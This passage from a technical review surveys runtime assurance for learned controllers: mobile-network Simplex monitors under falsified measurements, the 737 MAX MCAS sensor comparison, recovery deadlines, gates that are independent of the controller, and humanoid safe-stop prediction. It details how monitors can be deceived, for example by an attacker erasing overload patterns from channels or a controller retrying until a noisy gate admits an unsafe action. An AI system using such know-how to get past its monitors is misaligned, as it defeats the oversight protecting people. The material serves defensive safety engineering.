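Even if the software reports the PLC's record accurately, that record may not match the physical machine. In one of the tests by Köhle and colleagues, an assembly station reported that it had inserted blocks when it had placed none. A check against the station's own record would have missed the error. The agents had to send the product to a separate inspection station, infer that the assembly station was faulty and use another one. Two of the three arrangements of agents did this in all ten runs, and the third did it in seven.

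XAIR therefore establishes only that the stated assumptions still hold according to the available records, not that the movement is safe. A separate safety-rated system still handles force limits, collision protection and emergency stops, and emergency stop signals never pass through XAIR.

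## Mobile networks and aircraft when measurements contradict one another

In the factory cell, the PLC has the authoritative record of whether the line is running. An assurance layer for a mobile network or an aircraft often has no such record, only several measurements and predictions that may all be recent and still disagree. Newer readings won't resolve the disagreement if one of the sources is wrong.

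### An approval that a forecast contradicts

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes a hypothetical mobile network with several learned controllers. To save energy when traffic is low, one of them proposes turning off a carrier, one of the frequency channels on which a base station transmits. The proposal assumes that traffic is below a threshold, that the remaining capacity is sufficient, and that no other controller needs the carrier. All three assumptions are true, so the assurance layer approves the proposal. Before the carrier is turned off, a second controller forecasts a surge in traffic and requests more capacity.

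Nothing has malfunctioned. Traffic may still be low, so a fresh reading would support the original decision, but another controller now needs the carrier.

Belter and Głąbowski propose recording each decision as an action together with the assumptions and resources it depends on. When one of these changes, the assurance layer checks the decision again. In the example, the layer gives service priority over energy saving and reduces the carrier's power instead of turning it off. It could also delay or reject the action, or turn the carrier back on if it was already off.

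A neural network can't supply a reliable list of its own assumptions, so the assurance layer would build one from the operator's rules, the mobile network's state at the time of the decision, partial explanations of the model's output, and the outcomes of earlier decisions. Where the list is incomplete, the layer would at first treat any change in the relevant conditions as a reason to doubt the decision. Like the broad version checks in the factory cell, this would cause many false holds, since mobile traffic changes all the time.

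The check also has to be fast. In O-RAN, an open design for radio networks, the faster control loops take between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. If the controller needs 60 milliseconds of a 100-millisecond loop and the action takes another 20, the assurance layer has 20 left. Comparing every pair of 20 controllers would take 190 comparisons, so Belter and Głąbowski suggest comparing only controllers that share a resource. They have not yet tested the design in experiments.

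Their example also includes no check on the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the network wastes some energy. A false measurement could do more damage if it made an overloaded network look safe.

### Detecting a false reading and identifying the true one

Suppose several independent sensors measure the same quantity exactly, except that up to s of them may give false readings. With s + 1 sensors, at least one is correct. Any false reading will differ from the correct one, so the assurance layer can detect that at least one reading is false.

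If up to s sensors can give false readings, identifying the true value takes 2s + 1 sensors. At least s + 1 of them then agree on the true value and outnumber any that agree on a false one. With only 2s sensors, half might read 10 and the other half 20, and either half could be false.

| Sensors | False readings the layer can detect | False readings it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
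| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

A disagreement between two sensors can therefore justify a veto when one may be wrong, but it can't show which reading to use. Neither number of sensors is enough if more than s fail. For example, two sensors that fail in the same way agree with each other, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault.

The same reasoning extends to sensors that measure different parts of a system. *On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) shows that an estimator can detect up to q false sensors exactly when the readings still determine the system's state after any q sensors are removed. To recover the state, the readings must still determine it after any 2q are removed, a condition that *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls 2q-sparse observability. If all the sensors measure one quantity, at least one must remain after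 the removal, so detection again requires q + 1 sensors and recovery requires 2q + 1.

### When a monitor can tell whether to switch

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) examines when a Simplex monitor can still determine whether to hand over to the fallback if an attacker controls some of the measurements. The learned controller balances load between the cells of a mobile network, the areas that individual transmitters serve. Many of the measurements come from phones, which an attacker can buy cheaply.

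The model is linear:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k) + a(k).

Here x lists how far each cell's load is from its target, where 1 means overload. The matrix A describes how load spreads to neighbouring cells, u is the controller's action, and w is an outside disturbance. The monitor receives the measurements y, which contain noise v and the attacker's changes a. The attacker can put any values on up to q channels, always the same ones, and can also influence the learned controller.

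The monitor doesn't need to know the load everywhere, only whether the network is safe. Al-Eryani writes the quantities that matter for safety as Hx, so H might pick out one important cell or add up the load in all of them. The exact condition is that, for every set Γ of 2q channels,

N(A, C without Γ) ⊆ ker H.

The left side contains every difference between two states that never shows up in the remaining channels, and the right side contains every difference that doesn't affect safety. The condition therefore requires that, after any 2q channels are removed, two states that look the same in the rest are equally safe.

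Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the monitor to keep the network safe, whatever the learned controller does. The proof assumes noiseless measurements, an immediate switch, and a controller able to push the network into the states the attacker wants to hide. It applies only to monitors that let the controller run until the network leaves an inner region, the trigger set. Without that restriction, a monitor could always keep the network safe by handing over control too often.

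### An attack with two explanations

Al-Eryani simulated six cells in a ring, with one phone-based measurement per cell and two base-station counters that phones can't falsify. If every cell must stay within its limit, this network tolerates one false channel, but the simulated attacker controlled two.

The attack uses a pattern of overload that shows up on only four of the eight channels. The attacker erases it from two of them and leaves it on the other two. To the monitor, either the network is overloaded and the first two channels are false, or the network is fine and the other two are false. Both explanations require two false channels, and more computing power can't determine which is right.

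Five monitors faced this attack, with no measurement noise and a safety limit of 1.

| What the monitor does | Fallback takes over | Largest load deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the explanation the attacker prefers | Never | 52.9 |
| Fits one estimate to all the readings | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Hands over when the explanations conflict | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Hands over when the worst explanation reaches the trigger | Step 13 | 0.58 |
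| Same, but uses an old estimate | Step 18 | 18.5 |

The second monitor, which uses ordinary least squares, kept the network safe even though it has no protection against false readings. This is weak evidence in its favour, because the attacker had not designed the attack to deceive it. An attacker who can write any value on a channel could probably find a value that deceives this monitor.

Preparing for the worst explanation gave the learned controller eight more steps than handing over at the first conflict. In the last row, the monitor still prepares for the worst explanation but ignores the age of its evidence. It needs a series of readings to work out which states are possible, so its estimate describes the network as it was when the series began. Unless the monitor projects that estimate forward, it switches two steps after the network becomes unsafe.

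A monitor that assumes the worst case can keep the network safe without Al-Eryani's condition, as long as the attacker stays within the assumed number of channels, but it needs the condition to avoid unnecessary handovers. With too few reliable measurements, it may keep the learned controller out of command permanently. An attacker who can raise the load to the trigger level can still force a handover at any time.

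The guarantee also assumes that the fallback can bring the load back down, which would be doubtful if the fallback had to rely on the same contradictory readings.

### How much noise the monitor can tolerate

Noise can make two explanations differ slightly even without an attack. Al-Eryani uses a margin γ to measure how strongly a safety-relevant difference still shows up after removing the worst 2q channels. If the total noise in the series of readings is at most n, two explanations can differ by at most 2n/γ in the safety-relevant quantity.

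Suppose the controller should be free to run while that quantity is at most τ₀, and the monitor hands over at τ. The worst explanation of a harmless state could be as high as τ₀ + 2n/γ, so the monitor avoids false holds only if

γ ≥ 2n / (τ − τ₀).

In one of Al-Eryani's examples, γ is 0.913, τ₀ is 0.20 and τ is 0.30. The network can then tolerate noise of up to about 0.046. Raising the trigger would allow more noise but leave the fallback less room to recover.

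The margin also matters when engineers estimate the model from data. With a model whose error was only 0.14%, the ring appeared to tolerate three false channels, when the true number was one. The ring's symmetry completely hides some overload patterns. The small error broke that symmetry in the estimated model, so the patterns left a trace there, but one too small for any real monitor to detect through the noise. Requiring a margin of at least 0.001 gave the correct answer.

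### Trusted counters

An operator can protect the network by adding measurements that phones can't falsify, or by defining safety more narrowly.

| Six-cell network | False channels tolerated |
|---|---|
| Two trusted counters, every cell must be safe | 1 |
| Two trusted counters, one cell must be safe | 2 |
| Two trusted counters, total load must be safe | 3 |
| Three trusted counters, every cell must be safe, any channel may be false | 2 |
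| Three trusted counters, every cell must be safe, only phone channels may be false | 6 |

Total load is easier to protect because the attacker's pattern can raise the load in some cells and lower it in others, which leaves the total unchanged. But an operator can't choose this definition just for convenience, because one overloaded cell could cut off an emergency call even when the total is safe.

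The third counter makes such a difference because three counters can determine the load in every cell without the phones, so the monitor can ignore the phone channels even if all six are false. The location of the counters also matters. With two counters in adjacent cells, the monitor tolerated two false channels, but with two as far apart as possible, it tolerated only one. Al-Eryani warns that the opposite could be true in a different network.

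Checking whether the controllers agree with each other is no substitute for checking their readings. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by comparing each one's reports with what the others expected. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. During the attack, every agent reasoned correctly from false readings, and no score fell below 0.48 even though the network became unsafe. The stalled monitoring service in He and Yu's study caused a similar false agreement.

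An attacker can also overload the network without falsifying anything, by making phones generate real traffic. The monitor then measures the true load and correctly hands control to the fallback. In a separate simulation, the fallback kept the network safe with up to two extra sessions per period. It failed at five because it couldn't shed load fast enough, a problem that more sensors would not have fixed.

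All these results come from simulations, and the exact numbers in the tables apply only to this small ring. The simulated attacker also knows the network's model perfectly. With a 1% error in that knowledge, the false readings revealed the attack in 92% of random trials. A real attacker might therefore have a much harder time. However, the proof doesn't cover an attacker who can switch between channels, which might make the attack easier.

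### Two sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a simpler version of the problem. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a conventional program, not a learned controller. When the pilot is flying manually with the flaps up and the nose gets too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. This makes the control column feel heavier, as the certification rules require.

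The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has a sensor for it on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS acted on only one of them. In October 2018 and March 2019, falsely high readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) notes that the first aircraft to crash had a replacement sensor miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The electronics worked normally, so the flight computer received the wrong angle marked as valid.

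The redesigned software compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set period, it disables MCAS and the related Speed Trim function for the rest of the flight. This rule is latching, so MCAS stays off even if the readings agree again. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), mechanics must then repair the system before the next flight.

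Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. A smaller threshold would cause more false holds, while a larger one would let bigger errors through. A separate cockpit warning that the sensors disagree appears only when they differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A steady difference of 7 degrees would therefore disable MCAS and turn on its failure light, but would not trigger that warning.

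Errors below 5.5 degrees still reach MCAS. To limit their effect, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. If the previous result was 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 7, the new result is 3. One slightly high sensor can't activate MCAS on its own, because a result that was below the fixed activation threshold can rise above it only if both sensors read above it.

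When the electronics detect a broken sensor circuit, the redesigned software can identify which sensor has failed, so it ignores that sensor and keeps MCAS running on the other one. If the sensors disagree but both readings appear valid, the software has no way to choose between them, so it turns MCAS off.

Running on one sensor brings back the original weakness for the rest of that flight. If the second sensor then gave a false high reading, there would be no other reading to check it against. Both sensors could also fail in the same way at the same time. The FAA considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and the redesign has protections besides the comparison that limit the consequences. MCAS can now activate only once each time the measured angle gets too high, and the pilots can overcome the resulting movement with the control column alone.

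Boeing also added a comparison between the two flight computers that stops either one from moving the stabiliser wrongly. During test flights, slight differences in the computers' input data triggered a warning light, so Boeing revised the software to make the standby computer use the same data as the active one for this comparison. That avoids false alarms, but it means the comparison can detect a faulty computer but not a faulty sensor.

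### When losing the function is itself a risk

During the public consultation, families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, British pilots and others asked for a third source of angle-of-attack data. With three, the software could discard a reading that differed from the other two and keep MCAS running. The FAA declined to require a third source because tests and analysis had shown that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS.

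In general, a function must survive any single failure if the aircraft needs it for continued safe flight and landing. An aircraft with two engines, for instance, has to be able to land with one. If the aircraft can do without a function, the designer may let it shut down.

If MCAS is shut down and the pilot pulls the nose too high, the column won't become as heavy as it should, which makes it easier to pull further. The pilot can still push the column forward to recover. The missing force matters only if the aircraft reaches an angle well outside normal flight, which should be rare. But a faulty sensor can also trigger several misleading cockpit indications at once, so the crew may be distracted while MCAS is unavailable.

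Shutting MCAS down when its two sensors disagree seems reasonable, since the old design showed how dangerous it was to keep acting on a false reading. It would be wrong to do the same for a function that the aircraft can't fly without, because any single faulty sensor could then disable it. Such a function needs at least three independent measurements to survive one false reading. If it starts with three and discards a faulty sensor, it has the same problem as MCAS when the remaining two disagree, because it can't tell which one is wrong.

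A third sensor of the same type would not protect against every fault. If ice jammed two of the three at the same angle, they would outvote the one that still worked. Some commenters therefore suggested calculating the angle from other flight data, which would be less likely to fail for the same reason.

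## Controllers that keep adapting after they were certified

MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight once its sensors disagree, which is acceptable because the aircraft can fly without it. This kind of latching rule is harder to justify when the blocked component is adapting to a fault. An adaptive controller changes its own behaviour during operation, so it no longer matches the version that engineers certified. The machine it controls can also change, for example when a thruster fails. Either change can make the certification evidence expire even when every sensor reading is recent and correct.

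In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby considers controllers that adapt to aircraft damage. To certify one, engineers must state what damage they assume, which Rushby thinks is almost impossible to do usefully. Part of a flight surface, for example, might have come off cleanly or might still be flapping. One possible design uses a conventional controller until the aircraft is damaged and then switches to an adaptive one, but Rushby thinks nobody could certify an automatic switch. More recent designs leave the adaptive controller uncertified and rely on the assurance layer around it, which then has to decide how long to let the controller try.

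### A deadline for recovery

Both the latched and unlatched layers that Hobbs and colleagues describe can interrupt a controller at the first breach, which may be just when it is learning what has gone wrong. The interruption is worse with a latched layer, because the controller doesn't get command back when the violation clears.

*Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) studies this problem on a simulated spacecraft with faulty actuators. In one fault, an actuator pushes opposite to the commanded direction. The controller has to infer this from how the spacecraft responds, so its first commands may turn the spacecraft further from its target. If a latching layer trips at that point, the spacecraft enters a safe hold and stays there. Shojaei found that such a layer can suppress even a capable controller.

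This controller handled faults well when they were within the range it had met in training. It recovered from 97.8% of reversed actuators and 94.4% of faults that changed an actuator's strength. A conventional controller that ignored faults recovered from none, and the best conventional adaptive method recovered from 55% of the changes in strength. Latching to a fallback that ignores the fault could therefore be a poor choice.

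Shojaei instead proposes a recovery-deadline certificate. The assurance layer lets the controller adapt until a deadline and blocks it if recovery hasn't occurred by then. The deadline comes from conformal prediction, the ranking method that Iqbal used for pedestrian margins. This method could use recorded recovery times to set a deadline that a new successful recovery has a 95% chance of meeting.

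With the certificate, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the layer still caught cases where the controller failed to recover. That percentage doesn't measure what a failing controller did before its deadline. Suppose 1,000 faults change an actuator's strength and the controller would eventually recover from 944 of them. A deadline that 95% of those recoveries meet would needlessly block the other 47 or so. In the 56 cases without a recovery, a failing controller would stay in command until the deadline. A later deadline would reduce the number of needless blocks but give each failing controller more time to do harm.

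Waiting for the controller to recover is also less worthwhile when the fault is unfamiliar. A retrained version of the controller recovered only 57–67% of the time from faults outside its training range, so at least a third of the waits would end in failure. Recovery times recorded inside the range wouldn't give a valid deadline for these faults. Quadrupling the training data from inside the range made performance worse, and Shojaei concludes that the variety of faults matters more than the amount of data.

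### Retraining without a new safety argument

A recovery deadline applies to only one version of a controller. Retraining can change how long recovery takes, so the engineer would have to record new recoveries and recalculate the deadline. The Simplex architecture is meant to avoid this repeated work by basing the safety argument on the monitor and fallback. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove when this approach works and show that a common way of building a gate makes it fail.

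The faulty pattern tests each proposed action separately. Suppose the gate sees the machine's state only through noisy measurements and passes an unsafe action at most 5% of the time. Here, an action counts as unsafe if it could break the safety requirement or leave the fallback unable to recover. The 5% limit applies to one proposal, but a planner can submit another after each refusal. If all k proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

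1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ.

| Unsafe proposals | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 100% | 5% |

In Wan and colleagues' example, each proposal is dangerous because of a different part of the machine's state, and the gate has one noisy reading of each part. Each new proposal adds another chance that noise will hide a danger. A retrained controller that proposes a wider variety of actions, or retries more often, can therefore raise the risk even if it isn't malicious and nobody changes the gate.

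The remedy is to calculate the whole set of permitted actions without using the controller's proposals, and to limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action. The controller can then retry any number of times, because every action that passes comes from that set. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a limit on admitted unsafe actions that holds for every controller.

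The gate builds such a set from incomplete measurements by keeping a range of states the machine might be in and permitting only actions that are safe in all of them. The range has to contain the true values of all the variables at once. Thirteen separate 95% ranges with independent errors do this only 51% of the time.

The probability of breaking the safety requirement during a run is then at most

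Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η,

where Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the range, ε_t is the probability that the gate's calculation goes wrong at step t, and η is the risk left over from the design-time proof. If Γ is 1%, η is 0.1% and the calculation involves no randomness, the limit is 1.1%. A random calculation that fails just 0.01% of the time at each of 1,000 steps would raise it to 11.1%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation, which leaves estimating the state as the only statistical part of the gate.

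The controller must also have no other route to the actuators, and its own reports must not loosen the gate, so a rule that skips the check when the controller reports high confidence would break the guarantee. Several gates on separate channels would need a new analysis. But if these conditions hold and retraining leaves the state estimate, the gate's calculation and the fallback unchanged, the safety argument still holds. If the controller gets worse, the gate refuses it more often and the system spends more time on the fallback.

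No gate can avoid false holds when safe and unsafe states look alike. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let α be the greatest acceptable probability of permitting something unsafe in the bad state, β the greatest probability of refusing the action in the good one, and δ a measure of how well the measurements distinguish the two, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then

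α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With δ at 0.1 and α at 0.05, β must be at least 0.85, so the gate may have to refuse this action 85% of the time even when it is safe. Better measurements could help. Otherwise, engineers have to rule out the bad state at design time, find an action that is safe in both states, or accept the fallback.

All of this keeps the safety argument valid when the controller changes, but not when the machine changes. Engineers use a model of the machine to work out which actions are safe. If a reversed actuator makes that model wrong, a gate that hasn't changed will be applying an expired certificate.

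### Testing a certificate while the machine runs

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests learned barrier certificates during operation. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to each state. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 outside the safe region, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting value of B, so a machine that starts in a state where B is 0.03 has at most a 3% chance of leaving. When engineers train B as a neural network, the condition on its average may fail in states that the training data missed, or stop holding when the machine changes.

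*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) describes an earlier monitor that reports a violation as soon as an observed state breaks one of the certificate's conditions. This suits machines whose motion has no random component. With random motion, B can rise at one step without contradicting a certificate that limits only the average, so Cao and colleagues accumulate evidence over many steps.

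Their monitor keeps a score M, which starts at 1 and changes at every step:

new M = old M × (1 + λ × change in B).

λ works like the size of a bet that B will rise. The monitor sets it using only earlier changes in B and caps it at 1/B so that M can't become negative. If λ is 4, a rise of 0.02 in B multiplies M by 1.08, and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.92. The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false alarm rate, so a 5% rate gives a threshold of 20.

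Repeating an ordinary 5% test on ten independent sets of data would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The score avoids this because bets against a valid certificate can't make money on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and stops on reaching 20 can succeed at most 5% of the time with such bets, because a higher success rate would bring the average final holding above 1. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the probability that M *ever* reaches the threshold, so the monitor can check at every step without raising the false alarm rate above that limit. In simulations with valid certificates, this monitor raised an alarm in at most 0.9% of runs from any tested starting state.

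The guarantee covers one run, after which M returns to 1. A hundred runs could therefore produce five false alarms on average. To keep the probability of any false alarm across all hundred runs at 5%, the threshold for each run would have to be 2,000.

An early fall in B can also mask a later rise when the monitor sets its next bet. Cao and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of past changes by 8% at every step, so after nine steps a change has less than half its original weight. Without this discount, the monitor detected far fewer invalid certificates.

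An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer holds, not a prediction of harm. In one simulation, an added disturbance invalidated the certificate. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but the system never left the safe region. A machine may also approach danger without triggering an alarm if its behavior remains consistent with its certificate.

### Stopping a faulty robot arm

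Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and the researchers introduced six faults, including rotated movement commands and a constant push on the hand. A run lasted up to 15 seconds and counted as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, the robot stopped and locked its brakes.

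The test used an α of 10% and compared three thresholds. One started high to avoid stopping the arm for brief disturbances, and another started low to catch problems sooner.

| Threshold for M | Runs with an alarm, of 180 | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop | Not applicable | 83 | 12 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 63 | 65 | 12 |
| Stays at 10 | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 137 | 19 | 10 |

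The threshold that started low prevented 64 unsafe runs, but two fewer tasks were completed. It also weakened the guarantee because its false alarm rate could be as high as 27%, although it triggered no alarms in the 30 runs without a fault.

The stops reduced completed tasks only slightly, partly because the faults had already ruined most of the work. The weaker of two constant pushes is a fairer test of needless stops. No run with that fault left the workspace even without a stop, but the monitor raised an alarm in 15 of 30 runs, and completed tasks fell from 12 to 10. These were not necessarily statistical false alarms, because the certificate may well have been invalid in those runs.

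Some exits were too fast for any of the thresholds to catch. In the fastest cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or just under two seconds. The cap on λ limits how quickly the monitor can respond, because when B rises without falling back, M can't grow by a larger factor than B does. For instance, if B rises directly from 0.2 to 1, M grows at most fivefold, which isn't enough to reach a threshold of 10.

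### How long to wait

Adaptation can continue after an early stop. Cao and colleagues used three recorded runs at a time to estimate how each fault changed the arm's response, and corrected the controller's commands accordingly. With the threshold that started low, this raised completed tasks from 12 to 101 of 180 and left one unsafe run. For this arm, stopping and then correcting the controller between runs worked much better than letting the faulty controller continue.

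But stopping early also shortened the recordings. In the bowl task with the two largest rotations, the low threshold stopped the arm after 23 to 38 steps, and only 1 of 20 corrected runs succeeded. With the constant threshold, the recordings were somewhat longer and 16 of 20 succeeded. But across all the faults, the constant threshold allowed about twice as many unsafe runs before the correction. Shojaei's spacecraft has the same difficulty, since the movements that reveal a fault can also cause harm.

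A robot arm can lock its brakes while engineers correct its controller, so an early stop is easier to accept. When the fallback has to keep steering, the time left to switch depends on what the fallback can still do. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) uses this limit to decide when to switch, and lets the controller run without interference until shortly before the last moment at which the fallback has a certified way to recover. This method requires an accurate model of the fallback's behaviour, but not of the controller's.

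Combining this limit with a recovery deadline would give two times to compare. Suppose a controller usually corrects a pointing fault within 12 seconds, and the fallback can recover from an error of up to 10 degrees. If the error grows by 0.5 degrees per second, the fallback can wait 20 seconds, so the controller can use its full 12 seconds. If the error grows by 2 degrees per second, the fallback must take over within 5 seconds. The layer should then block the controller, even though the controller would probably correct the fault, because waiting longer would give up a certified recovery for one that is only likely.

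This calculation supports waiting when a fault is slow and blocking early when it is fast, but the layer may not be able to distinguish the two. The fault may also have damaged the fallback. If both controllers use the reversed actuator, the 10-degree limit no longer holds, and handing over after 5 seconds could be worse than letting the adaptive controller continue. Separate actuators for the fallback would make the early handover safer but would require extra hardware.

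## Humanoid robots for which stopping is itself a hazard

When an alarm stopped the robot arm in the tests by Cao and colleagues, the arm locked its brakes and could hold its position indefinitely. A humanoid robot has to keep balancing after it stops. If the assurance layer cuts the power, the robot falls, perhaps onto the person the layer was meant to protect. Designers of most factory safety equipment assume that a machine without power is safe, which is not true of a standing humanoid.

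### When silence means stop

Factory machines often receive stop signals over a network. Safety networks send messages constantly, and the machine stops when they cease. If the network carried a message only when somebody pressed the emergency stop, a cut cable would leave the machine running with no way to stop it.

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains how this works in PROFIsafe, a common protocol for such networks. A safety PLC and the device it supervises exchange numbered messages. Each valid message with the next number restarts a watchdog timer in the device. If the timer runs out, the device goes to its safe state, for instance by stopping a motor. The watchdog time therefore limits how old the last valid message can be before the device does this.

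PROFIsafe numbers its messages because network switches store messages and may deliver an old one again. Both ends generate the same number sequence and include the current number in each message's checksum, so a repeated message fails the check and doesn't restart the countdown. After an error, the PLC normally sends zeros, which make the device cut its power, and an operator usually has to acknowledge the error before work resumes. PROFIsafe has a separate signal for devices that may need a different safe state, such as a burner's fan.

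A long watchdog time lets the machine keep running after the connection fails, while a short one stops it whenever a message is slightly late. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that frequent needless stops may tempt staff to tamper with or remove the safety functions. *Entering safety parameters*, a manual from the motor-drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE, recommends a watchdog time of at least three cycles of the safety program, typically 150 milliseconds or more.

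Wireless links make the choice harder. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) measured delays on a similar protocol, OPC UA Safety, in an office with other Wi-Fi networks nearby. The table shows the results with the strongest security settings.

| Link | Average delay | Longest delay in 10,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet cable | 4 ms | 10 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5 ms | 77 ms |
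| Private 5G | 31 ms | 59 ms |

A 70-millisecond watchdog would have caused no needless stops on the 5G link but at least one on Wi-Fi, although Wi-Fi was much faster on average. At one message every 50 milliseconds, 10,000 messages take just over eight minutes, so one late message in 10,000 would stop the machine about seven times an hour. A test this short also can't show the longest delay in a month of work.

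### The fail-passive gap

When a safety system cuts the power to a fixed robot arm, the arm stops and stays still without energy or computation. Engineers can also calculate how often such a stop will fail. In a Siemens reference design for emergency stops, the two monitored switches that cut the power have about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the whole chain, from the button to the switches, has about 7.

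In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried to build an equivalent chain around a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid a little over four feet tall. The robot carries small cubes between two stations in a 3 m by 1.5 m laboratory cell. A light curtain, which detects anyone breaking its beams, guards the open side. A safety PLC sends the stop signal by wireless PROFIsafe to a software PLC on the robot, which commands the balancing software to halt. The stop stays active until an operator resets it.

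Existing methods can assess the chain only as far as the PLC's stop message. In place of the reference design's two switches, the humanoid has proprietary balancing software with no established failure rate, running on a computer that is not safety-rated. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because machine safety standards assume a safe state that needs no power.

A robot in mid-step has to put its foot down before it can stand still, and an abrupt halt may tip it over. The shortest safe stopping time therefore depends on where the robot is in its stride.

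### Twelve broken connections

To test the watchdog, Ding and colleagues broke the connection in four ways while the robot was moving. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected its antenna, unplugged the wired link behind it, and stopped the safety PLC. They tried each method three times, and in all twelve trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

This is encouraging, but a robot that fell in 22% of such stops would still have about a 5% chance of completing twelve without falling. None of the four faults was in the robot itself, so the trials show that it stops when messages are lost, but not whether it can stay upright when its own computer, a sensor or a motor fails.

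Ding and colleagues have not yet measured how often the system stops needlessly, what share of the time it is available for work, or how many lost messages the watchdog can tolerate. They also do not have a full curve of stopping distance against walking speed or a failure rate for the whole chain. They do not claim that the complete robot meets any certified safety level.

The stopping time determines how far from the robot the light curtain must be. The standard formula is

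S = K × T + C,

where S is the minimum separation, K is the speed of an approaching person, T is the total time to stop, and C allows for reaching through the beams. For a walking person, K is 1.6 m/s. With T at 1.3 seconds, the first term alone is about 2.1 m, more than the cell's shorter side. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain. At 0.5 m/s, that could add up to 0.65 m.

Ding's worst-case estimate for T is 1.1 seconds, but this appears to allow 39 milliseconds for the wireless message instead of the full watchdog time of 192 milliseconds. Using the watchdog time raises the estimate to about 1.27 seconds, much closer to the slowest trial.

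### Predicting whether a stop will work

A stop that works in one posture may fail in another. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called PRISM to predict whether a G1 can stop safely from its present state. The fallback is also a trained controller, which brings the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default position. A stop succeeds if the robot gets there within a time limit without falling, colliding with anything or exceeding a joint limit.

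Failed stops would damage a real robot, and engineers can't easily put one back into the middle of a step. The researchers instead recorded states during normal work, loaded each one into a simulator, triggered the fallback and noted the outcome. The simulation experiments used 400 simulated starting conditions, and the hardware experiments used 40 recordings of the real robot. An augmented-reality headset overlaid a virtual workspace on the real robot, so a collision in the simulator did no physical damage.

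Most states are easy to classify, so PRISM's training concentrates on the difficult ones. It starts with three runs of the task and adds three more per round, sampling most densely where the current network makes large errors. After 17 rounds and 7,339 training examples, PRISM recognised 87.9% of unsafe states. A network trained on evenly spaced samples from the same number of runs recognised 89.2%, but needed 12,564 examples.

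Nearly 30% of the evenly sampled states were unsafe. The danger was greatest while the robot was picking up or putting down an object, not while it was walking. Typically its feet were still, but pressing the emergency stop would make its arms hit something on their way to the default position, because the fallback has no information about the surroundings.

### What a stricter threshold costs

PRISM gives each state a risk score and flags it as unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe states but also flags more safe ones. The last two columns below apply the simulation results to 1,000 states, of which 300 are unsafe, roughly the proportion in the task.

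| Threshold | Unsafe states caught | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 81.5% | 98.9% | 55 | 8 |
| 0.53 | 94.1% | 93.6% | 18 | 45 |
| 0.49 | 98.4% | 78.6% | 5 | 150 |
| 0.47 | 99.4% | 62.1% | 2 | 266 |

Sun and colleagues also report catching 99.73% of unsafe states with a strict threshold, but they don't report what share of safe states that threshold flags. The share is probably at least as high as in the last row, where PRISM flags 38% of the states in which the robot could have stopped safely. They have not connected PRISM to the robot's switching logic, so it is unknown how many fewer tasks the robot would complete.

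On five new runs by the real robot, PRISM correctly identified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. The simulator determined which states counted as safe or unsafe in these runs too, so the result shows that PRISM can handle real sensor readings, but not that its predictions match what would happen if the real robot stopped.

### Evidence that the fallback will work

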